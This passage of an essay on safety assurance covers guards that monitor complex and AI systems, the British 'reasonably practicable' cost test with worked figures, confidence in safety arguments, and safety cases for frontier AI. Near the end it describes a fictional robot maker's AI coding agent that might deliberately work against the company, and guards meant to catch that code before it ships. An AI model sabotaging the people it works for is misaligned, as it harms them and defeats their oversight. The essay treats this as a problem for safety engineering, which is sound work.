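The assessors need only assume here that the complex part is no more likely to fail if the guard is faulty. They don't have to assume that two programs fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's experiment refuted for the programs it tested. But their assumption does not hold if the complex part and the guard share a mistake about the world or depend on the same sensor. A guard using the same camera as Leveson's automated car would probably have detected the same phantom obstacle.

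A guard therefore needs its own way to sense the danger. The distance to a worker is easy to measure unless a shelf is in the way. Detecting that a pedestrian is about to cross is much harder, and a guard that could do it reliably might need to be as complicated as the system it monitors.

The guard also needs a safe action and enough time to take it. An airliner in flight can't just stop, as a warehouse robot can. Farrell and colleagues describe a drone for inspecting underground mines that retraces its path and lands when it loses its signal. Its developers had to analyse that manoeuvre for hazards too, because a collision in a mine could start a fire. Cruise's taxi dragged the pedestrian while carrying out an action that was meant to be safe.

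Every guard can also intervene at the wrong moment. The thrust-reverser lock, essentially a guard, did this at Warsaw, and MCAS did it on the two 737 MAX flights. If a guard's intervention can kill people, the developers have to show both that it will intervene when it should and that it will not intervene needlessly.

In 2000 Harper advised removing the AI component, isolating it behind conventional ones, or declining the project. A guard is a form of isolation, and the conditions above determine when isolation is possible. Removal still gives the strongest argument for safety. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of the fear that a civil nuclear reactor might explode like a bomb. The argument that "there is not enough fissile material in the core" is much stronger than a calculation that such an explosion is very unlikely. The hospital triage system DAISY, another of the cases in Farrell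 and colleagues' report, uses rules that clinicians wrote, and a clinician makes the final judgement. Doctors can check its reasoning, but its developers gave up whatever a learned model might have added.

Harper's third option is the one suppliers are least likely to take. An assurance case makes that option harder to avoid, because an unanswered doubt stays on the record and somebody has to sign that the doubt is negligible.

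### When another safeguard is worth its cost

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". They must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a miner killed in a collapse. The rule deliberately favours safety, so a measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit is still compulsory.

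The law sets no fixed multiple, so suppose "grossly" means more than three times the benefit, and each accident does £10 million of harm. A fleet of delivery vehicles will run for 10 million hours. Internal failures cause accidents at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. The environmental limit, which is the accident rate from events the vehicles can't handle, is 10⁻⁶ per hour.

| Measure | Accidents before | Accidents after | Averted | Most the owner must pay |
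|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut internal failures from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 0.01 | about 1 | about £30 million |
| Halve the environmental limit | 10 | 5 | 5 | £150 million |

Halving the limit is clearly better if it costs the same as the internal improvement and the owner can afford only one at first. If it costs more than about five times as much, the internal improvement prevents more accidents per pound.

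Under the rule Harper suggested, the developers could stop, because internal failures are already at a tenth of the environmental limit. He thought the rule might be a version of the British principle adapted to intelligent systems, but the two can give opposite answers. The British test compares the cost of a safeguard with the harm it prevents, even if something else causes ten times as many accidents. The proof of the seL4 kernel took 11 person-years, or about £2 million at £200,000 a year. If a proof of that size prevented one accident in this fleet, the owner would have to pay for it.

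Whether it would do so depends on how sure everyone is of the new figure. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for the overall risk R that includes the chance that the safety argument is wrong:

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

P is the confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if it is right, and R₂ is the risk if it is wrong. Suppose the developers are 99 percent sure that internal failures now occur at 10⁻⁹ per hour, but think the rate could be 10⁻⁵ if they have made a mistake. Then the overall risk R is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁷, no better than the rate they started with. Lowering R₁ to 10⁻¹⁰ would barely change R, while raising P to 99.9 percent would cut it by about nine tenths. Once a claimed failure rate is very low, extra money is usually better spent on finding out whether the claim is true.

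The environmental limit is even less certain, because it comes from records that are too short and lists that are incomplete. Suppose that halving it costs £40 million:

| True limit per hour | Accidents averted by halving it | Most the owner must pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.5 | £15 million |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5 | £150 million |
| 10⁻⁵ | 50 | £1.5 billion |

The measure is compulsory in the second and third rows but not in the first. If the engineers give the three rows probabilities of 25, 50 and 25 percent, the measure prevents 15 accidents on average, so they should buy it. But more than 12 of those 15 come from the third row, which the engineers think is probably not the true one. Before spending £40 million, they could pay £2 million to measure disturbances more carefully, which would have a 25 percent chance of saving them the whole £40 million.

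The third row also has two problems that the averages hide. First, halving the limit would still leave the fleet with 50 accidents. British regulators treat some risks as intolerable whatever it costs to reduce them, and a fleet like that should probably not be on the road. Second, the limit might be as high as 10⁻⁵ because of events that nobody has listed, and a measure against known events, such as keeping the vehicles indoors in high winds, would not halve it. If strong winds cause accidents at 10⁻⁶ per hour and unlisted events cause the rest, preventing half of the wind accidents averts only five out of 100.

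When most of the doubt is about unlisted events, it makes more sense to limit the harm they can do before somebody notices. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend assessing the decision as well as the system, by asking how much damage a wrong decision would cause before people detected it and whether they could recover. Even at an accident rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, we would expect only 0.1 accidents in a first trial of 10,000 hours. A decision that the owner can reverse after that trial needs less rigour than one that commits the whole fleet.

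The calculation also leaves out who bears the risk. Bloomfield and Rushby say that tolerability is a social and political matter, and report a judgement that people tolerate deaths caused by autonomous vehicles 100 times less than deaths caused by human drivers. Even if the arithmetic is careful, an owner who sets the value of an accident and the multiple without asking the public is making a political decision.

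### Systems built on machine learning

The objectives behind integrity levels are much less meaningful for a neural network. Its program is mostly a short loop that multiplies and adds, so a few tests can exercise every statement and decision in it. A network could therefore pass the Level A tests and still fail to recognise a cyclist. Engineers also cannot trace any one of its trained numbers to a requirement.

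Standards for cars put more weight on the conditions of use. ISO 21448 covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken, such as when a camera misreads a scene. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance for AI components in road vehicles, including how developers choose and check their training data. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the limits on where and when a car may drive, together with ISO 21448, as the automotive version of the safe operating limits in a nuclear plant. Such limits make the assumptions about the world narrower and easier to check, but developers still have to argue that they chose the right limits and that the car can detect when it is leaving them.

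General-purpose AI models are harder still, because their makers don't know whether a customer will use the model to write letters or to control a chemical plant, and so can't complete a hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby complained in 2024 that none of the company or national safety frameworks they had examined mentioned guards or layered defences. They compared the developers' approach to "the fox guarding the henhouse", because developers tested a model for bad behaviour and then adjusted that same model.

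*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to the most capable AI models. It reports significant doubt among practitioners that anyone can reliably put an absolute number on confidence in a safety case. It still uses the numerical method, because the numbers might show which of two cases is stronger even if neither number is accurate. It leaves open whether that is worth the effort.

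A newer problem is that AI can write the safety case. Producing a good one used to show that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this no longer holds when a model can generate a coherent document that nobody has thought through, especially under pressure to release quickly. They want the person who approves a deployment to show that they understand four things: the decision, how it is framed, the system in its surroundings, and the argument that it is safe. For each, the person must be able to explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise, and must record what they do not understand and whether it matters.

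The method also requires the safety case to list its simplifications and explain why each is true enough for the decision. Using Newton's mechanics for an airliner would be easy to justify, because engineers can calculate the error. The assumption that a model behaves in use as it did in testing would be much harder to defend.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional company that makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write their software. They considered the danger that the agent might deliberately work against the company. The exercise led them to change the system and the safety argument as well as the documents. One difficulty was that switching off a misbehaving agent would not affect code already running in customers' robots, so a guard would have to act before the code ships.

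The trial shows that people can apply the method, but not that it improves decisions. The researchers played the roles themselves and have not yet tried their proposed tests on real decision makers. The best ability to test first would be predicting what the system will do. An assessor could ask the person responsible for predictions in 50 situations they have not seen, run the system, and count how many were right. If that person does no better than someone who has never worked on the project, they should not be approving the system.

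The robot company still has Harper's three options. It can have people write the code that keeps workers safe. It can let the agent write the code and have a proof checker test it against a human-written specification, which suits a guard well. Or it can decline to use the agent. To choose well, the company needs to know what the agent's developer can show about it, but Barrett and colleagues report that frontier AI developers do not currently give customers a safety case for the model as a component. Until they do, a company that can't check the agent's output independently has good reason to leave the agent out of safety-critical work.
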